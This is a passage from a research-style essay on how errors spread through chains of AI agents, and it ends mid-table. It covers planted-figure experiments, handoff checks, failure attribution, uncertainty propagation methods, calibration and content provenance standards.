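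Using a stronger model as the auditor helped. On the Researcher's text, four other models found between 51.4% (Llama 3 70B) and 87.0% (Qwen3.5) of the errors. All four did better with percentages than with dollar amounts, since an altered percentage is often absurd, but a large company's costs could plausibly be a fifth higher. These rates cover only planted errors and don't show how often an auditor would flag a correct figure, so an auditor that flagged everything would score 100%.

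Detection might also fall for a simpler reason, that some errors drop out of the text. Singh and Pawar reran the chain with a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and tracked whether each false figure was still there. With no checks, 92.2% of the false figures appeared in the Analyst's text, 65.9% in the Writer's and 60.7% in the final report. A report of 300–500 words has no room for every number, so the Writer presumably left many out. If the original chain, which ran on GPT-4o-mini, lost figures at a similar rate, that could explain the whole decline in detection.

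The planted errors became fewer in this chain too. The reports didn't necessarily become more accurate, though, because the tracking seems to have covered only the false figure itself. If the Writer dropped the $71.2 billion but kept the 8.3% increase that the Analyst had calculated from it, the error would count as gone. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether the total number of errors rose or fell. The experiment also gives little support to Singh and Pawar's prediction that more than 60.7% of false figures would survive in an unchecked chain of six agents, because the share fell at every handoff they measured.

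### A chain that keeps the question in view

*Hallucination Cascade* studied mistakes the models made on their own rather than planted ones. Its main experiment ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten general topics such as photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original prompt and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new answer.

The researchers split every answer into separate claims and gave each a hallucination score between 0 and 1, based on a comparison with reference facts and a language model's judgement. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy, which they scored separately, also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The two scores don't add up to 1, so a hallucination score of 0.272 doesn't mean that 27% of the claims were false.

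Both scores could fall because the agents removed good material along with bad. Of the claims the researchers tracked from one agent to the next, the receiving agent corrected 35.2% and brought 19.4% closer to the facts. It repeated the error in 21.3% and made 7.3% worse. It deleted 11.4%, and distorted or needlessly removed 3.8% that had been correct.

However, the published averages suggest that every chain in the main experiment ran GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third, since GPT-5.3's average is identical to the average for first agents and Llama's is identical to the average for third agents. This weakens the main result, because the lower final score might mean only that Llama writes more cautiously than GPT-5.3. A further experiment tried all six orders of the three models, which helps to separate the effect of the model from the effect of its position in the chain.

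| Model that went last | Final hallucination score, two orders | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.263 and 0.271 | 0.772 and 0.769 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286 and 0.304 | 0.776 and 0.781 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.326 and 0.338 | 0.789 and 0.791 |

The choice of the last model clearly mattered. But GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 when it went last, compared with 0.42 when it went first, so reading the other models' answers seems to have helped it. That improvement is a little more than half of the drop in the main experiment. GPT-5.3's factual accuracy was about 0.79 in both positions, which suggests that the small loss of accuracy came more from Llama than from the chain.

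In *Hallucination Cascade*, a single model that could look up documents scored 0.352 on hallucination, worse than the three-agent chain, but 0.815 on factual accuracy, better than any of the chains. Another table in the paper gives 0.333 and 0.798 for what appears to be the same set-up, which doesn't change the comparison. For someone who mainly wants correct facts, one agent with sources looks like a better choice than three without them.

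### Why the two results differ

| | Financial chain | General-knowledge chain |
|---|---|---|
| What a later agent receives | The previous agent's text | The original prompt and all earlier answers |
| What it does | Turns the text into something else | Writes a new answer to the same question |
| Errors studied | Altered figures | The models' own mistakes |
| Main result | Detection fell from 72.0% to 50.9% | Hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272 |

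An agent can correct a claim only if it has information about the subject from another source. In the financial chain, the Writer has only the Analyst's text. In the other chain, the third agent can compare two earlier answers and return to the question. But the prompt contains no facts about photosynthesis, so much of the correction must come from what the models learned in training. Most models can explain how photosynthesis works, but few are likely to be able to state Boeing's costs for a particular year. The scores by topic fit this explanation. Answers about photosynthesis averaged 0.265 and answers about black holes averaged 0.487, which is a larger gap than the one between the first and last agents.

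The form of a claim also affects how easily agents can check it. When a second agent rewrites an answer about chloroplasts, the result is still a statement about chloroplasts, so the next agent can judge it directly. The financial agents kept changing the form of the claim, which made the Boeing error harder to check at each step.

These explanations are plausible, but neither experiment tested them. A test would repeat the measurements after giving the filing to every financial agent, or after hiding the prompt and earlier answers from the agents in the other chain. The kind of error might also matter. An altered figure is a random mistake that no other model would make on its own, but models trained on similar text may share a misconception about black holes and so not correct it in each other's answers.

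### Where should a check go?

A *handoff check* tests an agent's output against its source before the next agent receives it. Singh and Pawar recommend putting such checks early in the chain. They compared the Gemini chain with no checks, with one check after the Reviewer, and with a check at each of its three handoffs. Each handoff check was a program that compared the figures with the right answers, marked the wrong ones, and gave the next agent the figures to use instead.

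| | No checks | One final check | A check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| False figures still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no false figures left | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Consistency of the report (1–5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude from the gap between 58.4% and 16.2% that the timing of a check matters more than the method. But no agent came after the final check to make corrections, so it could only note the errors in a finished report. Its result was therefore bound to be close to the result with no checks, and the difference of 2.3 points is probably chance. The experiment compares checks that lead to corrections with a check that doesn't.

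A fairer comparison would let the final check send the report back for revision. In the detection experiment, the program with the right answers found 67.1% of the errors in the final text and 91.9% of those in the Researcher's text. Checking early would therefore probably still work better, though by much less than 42 points. It also saves work, because only one number has to be changed in the Researcher's text, before anyone has to recalculate the growth rate and rewrite the paragraph that explains it in the finished report.

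#### How much do the later checks add?

The check after the Researcher left 24.6% of the 346 errors unflagged, the check after the Analyst 48.3%, and the check after the Writer 89.3%. Singh and Pawar take the last figure to mean that errors are almost impossible to recover once they are part of a narrative, but it includes errors that were no longer in the Writer's text. Only 24.6% of the original errors were still there, and the check flagged 10.7% of the original number, or about 43% of those that remained. The same calculation gives 78% for the check on the Researcher and 74% for the check on the Analyst. Errors in prose do seem harder to catch, but the check on the Writer missed about 57% of those present, not 89%.

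Singh and Pawar also multiply the three rates to predict how many errors get past every check:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

By this calculation, the checks together should catch 89.4% of the errors, but they caught 76.9%. Multiplying is correct only if each check is as likely to catch an error that the others missed as any other error, and that was far from true here. The check on the Researcher missed 85 errors. At their average rates, the two later checks should have caught about 48 of those, but they caught about 5.

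All three checks were the same program with the same list of answers. If it can't match a figure because an agent wrote "71.2B" instead of "$71.2 billion", for example, it will probably fail again at the next handoff. Counting these checks as three safeguards is double counting, like treating three copies of a medical note as three confirmations.

Adding a different kind of check helps more. On the Researcher's text, the program alone found 91.9% of the errors, and together with GPT-4o it found 97.7%. GPT-4o may also have raised false alarms, which the experiment didn't count.

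Singh and Pawar advise builders with a limited budget to start with the check on the Researcher, since it made about 261 of the 266 catches. That is sensible, but they didn't test a chain with only that check. After it ran, 70.2% of the false figures still appeared in the Analyst's text, and the share fell to 24.6% only after the check on the Analyst. Perhaps the Analyst ignored some corrections, or mentioned the old figure alongside the new one. In either case, the later check may have helped by repeating corrections, even though it found few new errors.

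#### Would such checks work outside the experiment?

The program had the right answers, which most real checks don't. A company would first need software that can find the right line in the right filing. The method also works only for numbers. It could not have caught "Continue tacrolimus", the AI-written instruction that reversed a doctor's decision, because it contains no figure to compare. Errors smaller than 5% might often get through as well. Singh and Pawar didn't test any that small, and the program accepted differences of up to 2% to allow for rounding.

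Only one of the checks' 266 interventions rejected a correct value. In 87 of them, however, the next agent removed the false figure without putting in the right one, which left a gap in the report. Singh and Pawar attribute most of the drop in the consistency score, from 4.44 to 3.93, to these gaps. That drop may be partly noise, because the chain with no checks scored 0.28 lower than the chain with a final check, even though the two should have produced much the same reports. The model that gave the scores didn't have the filings either, so it would have scored a smooth report with a false figure higher than an accurate one with a gap.

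### Which step caused the failure?

If no check catches the error, someone may have to work out afterwards where the run went wrong. Researchers often test ways of doing this on Who&When. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes it as a collection of 184 failed runs by two systems of GPT-4o agents, with the decisive error labelled in each run. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), Zheng, Wu and colleagues asked newer models to read transcripts from Who&When and name the step that caused the failure. The short runs averaged 9 steps and the long ones 29.

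| Model | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs | Right agent, short runs | Right agent, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% | 62% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% | 65% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% | 57% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% | 62% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% | 67% | 82% |

Guessing a step at random would be right about 11% of the time in a typical short run and 3% in a typical long one, so these models are clearly using information in the transcripts. They still pick the wrong step in most long runs. Naming the agent is easier because one agent may take many steps in a run, and any of them counts. The unrounded percentages imply that the test included only 28 long runs, so the best and worst models in that column differ by four runs.

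Zheng and colleagues argue that larger models aren't reliably better at this. That holds among the seven small open models they tested. But none of those seven found the right step in more than 18% of the long runs with any of three prompting methods, while the models in the table found it in at least 25%.

The small models seem to contain more information about the failing step than appears in their answers. Zheng and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its answer. For the open model Qwen 7B, the probe picked the right step in 48% of the short runs, compared with 14% for the best prompt. Some of that gap may come from training. Unlike the model, the probe was trained on labelled runs from the same collection, so it could have learned patterns in that collection, such as where in a run the errors tend to fall.

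*StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) describes a specialised, lightweight program that found the failing step more accurately than methods based on language models, and took 79% less time than the fastest of them. It too adjusts its scores by a step's position in the run.

#### What counts as the cause?

Some of the models' "wrong" answers may be defensible, because researchers define the failing step in different ways. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts a step as failing if correcting it and letting the run continue would have turned failure into success, and notes that several steps in one run may pass this test. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead defines the failing step as the earliest one after which every possible continuation fails.

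In the Boeing report, the second definition attributes the failure to a different agent depending on who could have checked the false cost figure. Suppose the Reviewer had received the filing but overlooked the error. Correcting either the Researcher's step or the Reviewer's would have prevented the failure, so both pass the first test. The second definition attributes the failure to the Reviewer alone, because a careful review could still have caught the error. In the actual chain, the Reviewer never had the filing, so the failure became inevitable when the Researcher made the mistake, and the second definition attributes it to the Researcher.

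Zheng and colleagues cite *Seeing the Whole Elephant* as showing that access to the complete record of a run can substantially improve accuracy in finding the source of an error. The agents' stated confidence is a less promising guide. Lin and colleagues tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps. A handoff check avoids much of this searching because, when it finds an error, it also shows whose output contained it.

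### Do errors pile up in long tasks?

AI agents can complete some tasks that take skilled people hours, which would be unlikely if errors always accumulated. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, added in August 2025. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities needed for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon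 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones.

If an agent could never recover from a mistake and made mistakes at a constant rate, a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would allow only one mistake per 3.3 hours of human work, on average, and a horizon of 16 hours only one per 23 hours. Human programmers make mistakes far more often than that, but they run the program, see it fail and fix it, and agents can do the same. METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems.

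Agents also seem to fail more because they can't do a particular task than because slips accumulate along the way. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, which are close to GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an even chance of success, six attempts at a task (the number METR now uses) would all turn out the same way only 3% of the time.

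These results don't directly show how many errors agents repair. A test that records only the final result can't distinguish an agent that fixed ten mistakes from one that made none, and newer models surely make fewer mistakes. The tasks also differ from the financial chain because an agent working on a program keeps access to it and can test it at any time. METR's results are therefore evidence that errors need not multiply when an agent can check its work, but they don't apply to a chain of agents that has lost access to its source.

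The exact horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to account for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The rate of improvement hardly changed. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For GPT-5, that gives a range of about 1 to 5 hours.

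METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole rather than by an automatic test. Newsroom America describes two of the newer tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

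An agent can't fix a weak argument by running it, as it can with code, but training might also explain part of this gap. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, and Newsroom America notes that developers can use it most easily where a computer can tell success from failure. Models have therefore had far more practice at coding and mathematics than at choosing a research direction, and they might be better at coding and mathematics even if they never corrected a mistake during a task.

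## How can uncertainty be passed along with a result?

An agent that can't check its own claim can still tell the next agent how confident it is. The simplest way is to send a single confidence score. A list of alternative answers with probabilities gives the next agent more information. A designer can also run many sampled versions of the result through the whole pipeline, or pass on part of the upstream model's internal state. All of these methods are meant to approximate the average over possible upstream answers, which is lost when an agent passes on only a point estimate.

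### A single confidence score

A model can output its confidence as a number, or a program can compute a score from the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. Both methods take very little computation. The receiver can compare the score with a threshold and then carry on, search again or ask a person. But the score doesn't include other possible answers or the reason for the uncertainty. Lin and colleagues point out that an ambiguous request calls for a question to the user, while missing knowledge calls for a search, and the receiver can't choose between these from the score alone.

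In a long run, a program has to combine the scores from many steps. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, use a weighted root mean square, in which large values count for more than in an ordinary average:

U = √[ (1/N) Σ (W_i U_i)² ]

Here N is the number of steps, U_i is the uncertainty of step i, and W_i is its weight. If three steps have uncertainties of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.2, and all weights are 1, the result is 0.54. An ordinary average gives 0.43, and using only the last step gives 0.2, which leaves out the high uncertainty of the second step. SAUP raises a step's weight when the agent drifts away from the question, or when what it finds doesn't fit what it was looking for. The main version learns the weights from hand-labelled runs.

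Zhao and colleagues tested SAUP by AUROC (called AUC in earlier sections), which here is the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one. With GPT-4o on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each need several facts, SAUP scored 0.81, compared with 0.71 for the best single-step method. On HotpotQA, whose questions also need several facts, SAUP scored 0.778 and the best single-step method scored 0.772, but an unweighted geometric mean of the steps' uncertainties scored 0.785. The learned weights seem to help a lot on some tasks and not at all on others.

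A confidence score is more useful with a reason attached. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called AUQ in which the agent records a confidence between 0 and 1 at each step, along with a short explanation of its doubts. Both stay in its memory, where it can read them at later steps. If the confidence falls below a threshold, usually 0.8 or higher, the agent reconsiders the step three times in parallel, using the explanation as a guide. It then chooses the action with the highest combined confidence. If that confidence is still too low, the agent rereads its full history and tries again.

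In the simulated household ALFWorld, AUQ raised an agent's success rate from 63.6% to 74.3%. The published percentages fit a test of 140 tasks, which would mean 104 successes instead of 89. The agent succeeded on 92 tasks with stored confidence but no reconsidering, and on 102 with reconsidering but no stored confidence. Passing the uncertainty along therefore did little for success by itself, and most of the gain came from reconsidering. Storing the confidence did make it more realistic. The average gap between the agent's confidence at the end of a run and its actual success rate fell from 0.31 to 0.11.

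Zhang and colleagues report that AUQ corrects 14.3% of the basic agent's failures and spoils 3.6% of its successes. These must be shares of all tasks, because adding 14.3 to the basic agent's 63.6% success rate and subtracting 3.6 gives exactly the 74.3% achieved with AUQ. On that reading, AUQ fixed 20 of 51 failures and spoiled 5 of 89 successes. This is much better than the result for Llama 3.2, which spoiled more answers than it fixed when it read another model's arithmetic. Raising AUQ's threshold from 0.9 to 0.95 added many more model calls for little extra accuracy, because the agent began to double-check trivial steps.

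### A list of alternatives with probabilities

Suppose the Researcher in the Boeing chain had passed on two figures, $71.2 billion with a probability of 60% and $63.1 billion with 40%. The Analyst could compute the growth rate for both and update their probabilities in light of new evidence. If it found a remark in another document that was four times as likely under the lower figure, the odds would move from 60:40 to 60:160, giving the lower figure a probability of 73%. An Analyst that had received only "$71.2 billion, 60% confident" could lower its confidence in that figure, but it would have no alternative to replace it with.

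A list of possible answers and their probabilities needs an entry for "none of these". Otherwise the listed answers share all of the probability, and any unlisted answer has a probability of zero, which later evidence can't raise.

Short lists of alternatives take little space to send, but the number of combinations grows quickly. If each of four stages keeps five alternatives, the last stage has 5^4 = 625 combinations to handle. Some outputs are also hard to represent as a list. A model can rank five diagnoses, but a discharge summary could be wrong in thousands of small ways.

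### Many samples through the whole pipeline

Sampling avoids both problems. Finkel, Manning and Ng proposed it in *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors* (2006) for the chains of language programs then common. Each program picks one of its possible outputs at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and the next program treats that output as a fact. The whole chain runs many times, with fresh picks each time, and the final answers are counted. The paper reported gains over the usual method of passing along only each program's best guess on two tasks, working out who did what to whom in a sentence and judging whether one text implies another.

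In 100 runs for the patient whose record said "PE", the abbreviation would be read as a pulmonary embolus in about 80, and about 76 runs would end with "has taken blood thinners". That matches the correct probability of 0.76, even though no single run contains a probability. The method's main attraction is that it therefore works with downstream programs that accept only one plain input. However, 100 runs take 100 times as much computation as one. With 100 runs, chance also leaves an error of about 8 percentage points either way, and halving that error takes four times as many runs.

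Statisticians use the same idea, under the name *multiple imputation*, for datasets with missing values. They developed it for large public datasets, where one expert fills the gaps and many analysts with no training in missing data then use the result. The expert fills each gap several times with different plausible values and publishes several complete copies. An analyst runs the same ordinary analysis on each copy and combines the answers. In the rule that *Why and when multiple imputation works* sets out, the total variance is

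T = Ū + B + B/m

where Ū is the average variance within a copy, B is the variance between the copies' answers, and m is the number of copies. The last term allows for having only a few copies.

Suppose five copies of a study's data, each with the missing values filled in by different guesses, give average blood pressures of 124, 127, 125, 129 and 125, each with a standard error of 3. The combined estimate is their mean, 126. Its variance is the sum of the average squared standard error (Ū = 9), the variance between the five averages (B = 4) and a correction for using only five copies (B/m = 0.8). The total is 13.8, which gives a standard error of 3.7. An analyst with only one filled-in copy would report 3, because nothing in that copy shows which values were guesses.

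*UProp* uses sampling to estimate the uncertainty that an agent's step inherits from earlier steps. By default, Duan and colleagues sample ten complete runs. At every step of each run, the agent proposes ten decisions and follows one. The more the ten proposals differ from the one it follows, the more uncertainty the next step inherits. A five-step task therefore requires about 500 sampled decisions.

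In *UProp*'s tests, uncertainty inherited from earlier steps made up most of the total after the first few steps. Leaving it out lowered AUROC by 4 to 7 points on Linux operating system tasks. Averaged over five models, *UProp* scored 0.771 on those tasks, compared with 0.748 for the best alternative. On StrategyQA it scored 0.628 against 0.593, but guessing would score 0.5.

### An internal representation

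While a language model reads a text, it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, that hold far more information than the words it eventually writes. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) passes some of this information to the next step. The upstream model starts with a fixed list of candidate answers. For yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, a program adds each candidate to the model's input in turn, reads the hidden state and compresses it to 64 numbers. The next step gets the question, the candidates, their probabilities and the 64 numbers for each, but not the text the upstream model read. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network adjusts the probabilities, and in some versions the 64 numbers too.

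To test this, Shi and colleagues split up ordinary question-answering tasks. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the upstream model read the first third of the passage, and the receiver then got the second third, followed by the last. With the open model Qwen3-8B, LProp had an AUROC of 0.796, compared with 0.704 for AUQ, the best of its four rivals. It answered 83.1% of the questions correctly, versus 78.7% for UProp, the most accurate rival. It also used about 580 tokens per question, versus about 4,700 for AUQ, because it writes no reflections. LProp had the highest AUROC in all eight combinations of model and task.

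In one recorded case, a receiver revised an upstream model's probabilities on a statistics question with four options. The upstream model had given D 92% and B, the correct answer, 5%. After the receiver read a fresh derivation, B rose to 77% and D fell to 22%. A check of that derivation then raised B to 87%. By Bayes' rule, the first shift implies that the receiver treated the derivation as about 63 times more likely if B was correct than if D was. That is a lot of trust to place in text produced by another run of a small model. The researchers picked this case afterwards as an illustration, so it can't show how often such trust leads to the correct answer.

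Replacing the hidden states with something simpler gives a more informative comparison. The table shows how many questions Qwen3-8B answered correctly before and after the new evidence, depending on what the receiver inherited.

| Test | Before | Probabilities only | Short text summary | Full LProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (1,000 questions) | 709 | 781 | 825 | 840 |
| StrategyQA (480) | 313 | 320 | 352 | 361 |
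| MMLU mathematics (314) | 281 | 282 | 285 | 287 |
| HotpotQA (512) | 245 | 242 | 254 | 263 |

LProp came first on all four tests, but a summary of at most 128 tokens was close behind. On BoolQ, the summary delivered 116 of the 131 extra correct answers. For most builders the summary seems like the better choice, because it works with any model. LProp needs access to hidden states, which companies that sell models through an interface usually don't provide, and a different model can't use its numbers without retraining. The bare list of probabilities did much worse than the summary on three of the four tests, so knowing why an answer seemed likely appears to matter when new evidence comes in.

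Part of LProp's lead over its rivals probably comes from training. Its receiver for BoolQ was trained on 4,096 questions of the same kind, while AUQ needs no training. The rivals also did worse in LProp's tests than in their own papers. SAUP's AUROC on StrategyQA was 0.51, no better than guessing, although a similar version scored 0.76 with a different small model in the original tests. Both numbers may be right because the set-ups differ, but it seems safer to wait for an independent test of LProp before relying on its figures.

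LProp has been tested on only two models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and on questions with short answers that a program can mark. It also can't recover an answer missing from the upstream model's original candidate list, because the list never grows. On HotpotQA, where the list came from four sampled answers, the full system fixed only 21 of 267 wrong answers.

### Correcting a total with a small checked sample

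Often people need an overall figure rather than certainty about any particular output. A hospital may use a model to label 10,000 records to estimate what share of patients had some complication. The usual shortcut is to count the labels as if they were observations. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to use the labels without assuming they are all correct, by checking a small random sample and subtracting the model's average error.

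Suppose the model marks 30% of the 10,000 records as positive. Staff then check another 200 records, drawn at random from the same source. In these the model marks 31%, but the truth is 25%. The model overcounts by 6 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 30 − 6 = 24%. In symbols, with f for the model's label, Y for the truth, N unchecked records and n checked ones:

estimate = (average of f over N) − (average of f − Y over n)

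The same calculation can also be read as a correction to the sample's 25% rate of real positives. The model marked 31% of the sample as positive, compared with 30% of the full set, so the sample probably had a slightly higher share of real positives too, and the estimate for the full set comes down by a point to 24%.

The remaining error depends mostly on how erratic the model is in the checked records. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the 95% interval as the estimate plus or minus

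1.96 × √( variance of (f − Y)/n + variance of f/N )

Suppose the model wrongly marked 16 of the 200 records and missed 4. The three ways of using the data then compare as follows.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count all 10,000 labels as observations | 30% | 29.1–30.9% |
| Use only the 200 checked records | 25% | 19.0–31.0% |
| Correct the labels with the checked records | 24% | 19.6–28.4% |

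Counting the labels gives by far the narrowest interval, but that interval is probably in the wrong place. The corrected interval is about as narrow as the one staff could get by checking 370 records without a model.

With a bad model, the corrected estimate can be less precise than one from the checked records alone. If the model had wrongly marked 36 records and missed 24, its overcount would still be 6 points, but the interval would widen to 7.6 points either way, compared with 6.0 for the checked records alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by adjusting how much weight the model's labels get, down to zero.

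The method assumes that the checked records are a fair sample of the ones the model labelled. If staff check only the cases that look suspicious, or only those from one ward, the 6 points may not apply to the rest. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some known differences between the checked records and the rest. The model also must not have trained on the checked records. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), its errors would then look too small and the interval would be too narrow. The correction applies only to the total. The hospital still doesn't know which of the model's 3,000 positive labels are wrong, so the correction doesn't help a program that reads one patient's label.

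### What if the upstream confidence is wrong?

Because people measure the model's errors, prediction-powered inference doesn't need the model's confidence to be accurate, but the other methods do. Suppose the upstream model gives the embolus a probability of 0.8, but such readings are right only half the time. The correct chance of blood thinners is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. Averaging with the stated 0.8 gives 0.76, which is too high, but closer than the 0.9 that comes from treating the embolus as a fact.

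If the model is underconfident, and readings it assigns a probability of 0.8 are right 99% of the time, the correct chance is 0.893. Averaging with the stated 0.8 still gives 0.76, while treating the reading as certain gives 0.9, which is very close to the correct value. Passing on a poorly calibrated probability can therefore cause a larger error than ignoring it.

With agents, overconfidence seems to be the bigger worry. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, measured the average gap between agents' stated confidence and how often they were right. The gap was 12 percentage points on simple factual questions, 45 on graduate-level science questions and 66 on Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of very hard expert questions. The models were mostly from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better calibrated. Lin and colleagues cite earlier evidence that training on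 human ratings can make a model's stated confidence less reliable.

A confidence threshold also never catches a confident mistake. In AUQ, the agent reconsiders only steps where its confidence is low, and reconsidering can make matters worse. Zhang and colleagues found that it often raised the agent's confidence more in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. This was partly because successful runs started with high confidence and had less room to rise, but reconsidering still sometimes raised the agent's confidence in a bad plan. They also warn that very small models are poor at expressing uncertainty. When Shi and colleagues ran AUQ on Mistral 7B, its AUROC was below 0.5 on three of four tests, meaning that on those tests it tended to give its wrong answers higher confidence than its right ones. On StrategyQA, it got 57% of all questions right, but only 51% of the half it was most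 confident about.

As with the models that read reconstructed scans, a high AUROC doesn't show that an agent's probabilities are correct. A receiver that only stops the worst 10% of cases doesn't need correct probabilities, but one that computes an average does.

Zhang, Xiong and Wu try to correct the probabilities with a separate, simple statistical model. It uses 48 measurements of a whole run, such as how the agent's token probabilities change from step to step, and is trained on runs whose outcomes are known. A few hundred runs are enough. On Humanity's Last Exam this cut the gap from 66 points to 3. But AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64, so the corrected score was hardly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The statistical model had mostly learned that the agent usually fails on such questions. Lin and colleagues note that a forecaster who always gives the overall success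 rate is also perfectly calibrated. Such a score gives a receiver reason to distrust the agent's answers in general, but the receiver still has to go back to the source to find out which ones are wrong.

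## How should a model mark where its claims came from?

A confidence score can signal to the next system that a claim may be wrong, but anyone checking the claim has to know where it came from. Most standards attach that information to a whole file or database entry, whereas the errors that caused trouble in earlier sections were in individual claims, such as one cost figure or one drug instruction.

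### Marks on a file

The main standard for files is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or program that supports the standard attaches a signed record, called a manifest, to each picture or video. The manifest lists what made the file, how it was edited and which earlier files went into it. It also contains a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. To check a credential, software recomputes the hash, compares it with the one in the manifest, and verifies that the signature comes from a trusted signer. If the content has changed since it was signed, the hashes will differ.

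A valid credential therefore proves who signed the manifest and that the file hasn't changed since, but not that the picture is accurate. A credential on one of the "unmasked" pictures of the ICE agent in Minneapolis could have shown that an AI tool had edited a video frame. The standard also lets a program mark the region it changed, so the credential could have recorded that the tool drew everything below the eyes. But a viewer still wouldn't know how closely the drawn chin resembled the real one, or what other chins the tool might have drawn.

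A *watermark* is a pattern in the content itself, so it can survive when software strips out the manifest. In text, the pattern lies in the choice of words. In a design that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret rule divides the vocabulary in two before each token, and the model slightly favours one part, called the green list. Suppose the green list is half of the vocabulary and the model picks from it 70% of the time. A passage of 200 tokens then contains about 140 green ones. Text without a watermark would average 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.1, so the passage is 5.7 standard deviations above that average, which is very strong evidence of a watermark. With 20 tokens, the model would produce about 14 green ones, but ordinary text contains 14 or more about 6% of the time. A line as short as "Continue tacrolimus" has too few tokens for this test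 to detect a watermark.

A watermark is a pattern in the tokens a model picks, so it fades when another model rewrites the passage with new tokens. It also marks everything the model wrote, so it doesn't distinguish the accurate sentences in an AI-drafted note from the wrong ones.

### Marks on an entry in a record

W3C PROV, which the web's main standards body published in 2013, is a standard for recording how something came to exist. It distinguishes entities (things such as documents), activities (what produced or changed them) and agents (whoever was responsible). In the Boeing chain, the filing, the Researcher's text and the final report would be entities, and each model's run would be an activity. A reader could follow links such as "wasDerivedFrom" from the report back to the filing. But the same link would cover a correct copy of a figure, a wrong copy, and an explanation about supply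 chains that the filing didn't support.

Hospitals exchange data in a format called FHIR, whose Provenance resource applies PROV's ideas to medicine. The resource points to an entry, such as a prescription, and lists who or what created it, when, and from which sources. It can name an AI scribe as the author and a doctor as the verifier. But FHIR stores the resource separately from the entry, so a program that fetches only a patient's drug list won't receive it.

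FHIR entries for diagnoses also have an optional status, with values such as "provisional", "confirmed" and "refuted". This would have helped Hirschtick's patient, whose false history of a lung clot seemed confirmed because it had been copied many times. A doctor could have marked the diagnosis as refuted instead of adding another note. However, the status doesn't show what the doctor checked.

### The medical note's own labels

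Doctors have long sorted claims by origin. In the late 1960s the physician Lawrence Weed promoted a way of organising notes that developed into the four headings known as SOAP. "Subjective" is for what the patient reports, "objective" for measurements and examination findings, "assessment" for the doctor's conclusions, and "plan" for what happens next. The first three correspond closely to an attributed report, an observation and an inference. Bahamonde (2026), in *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts*, says that medical notes keep what was observed, inferred and verified distinct, and that hallucinations blur these distinctions.

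The headings work only while each sentence stays under the right one, and somebody had probably pasted "PE" under the wrong one. They can also mislead without any copying. Readers expect measurements under "objective", but a radiologist's reading of a scan usually goes there too, although it is an inference and a model may have filled in part of the scan. AI scribes have recorded physical examinations during telephone calls, and examination findings also usually go under "objective".

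### A record for a single claim

Attaching the label to the claim itself is more reliable. A *claim label* marks one statement as observed, quoted, calculated, inferred or generated. The label alone gives the receiver little to act on, so a minimal claim record needs seven fields. The table shows these fields for a face predicted from DNA and for the tacrolimus instruction that an AI scribe reversed. The probabilities, the recording and the technical details are invented for illustration.

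| Field | DNA-predicted face | Drug entry in a clinical note |
|---|---|---|
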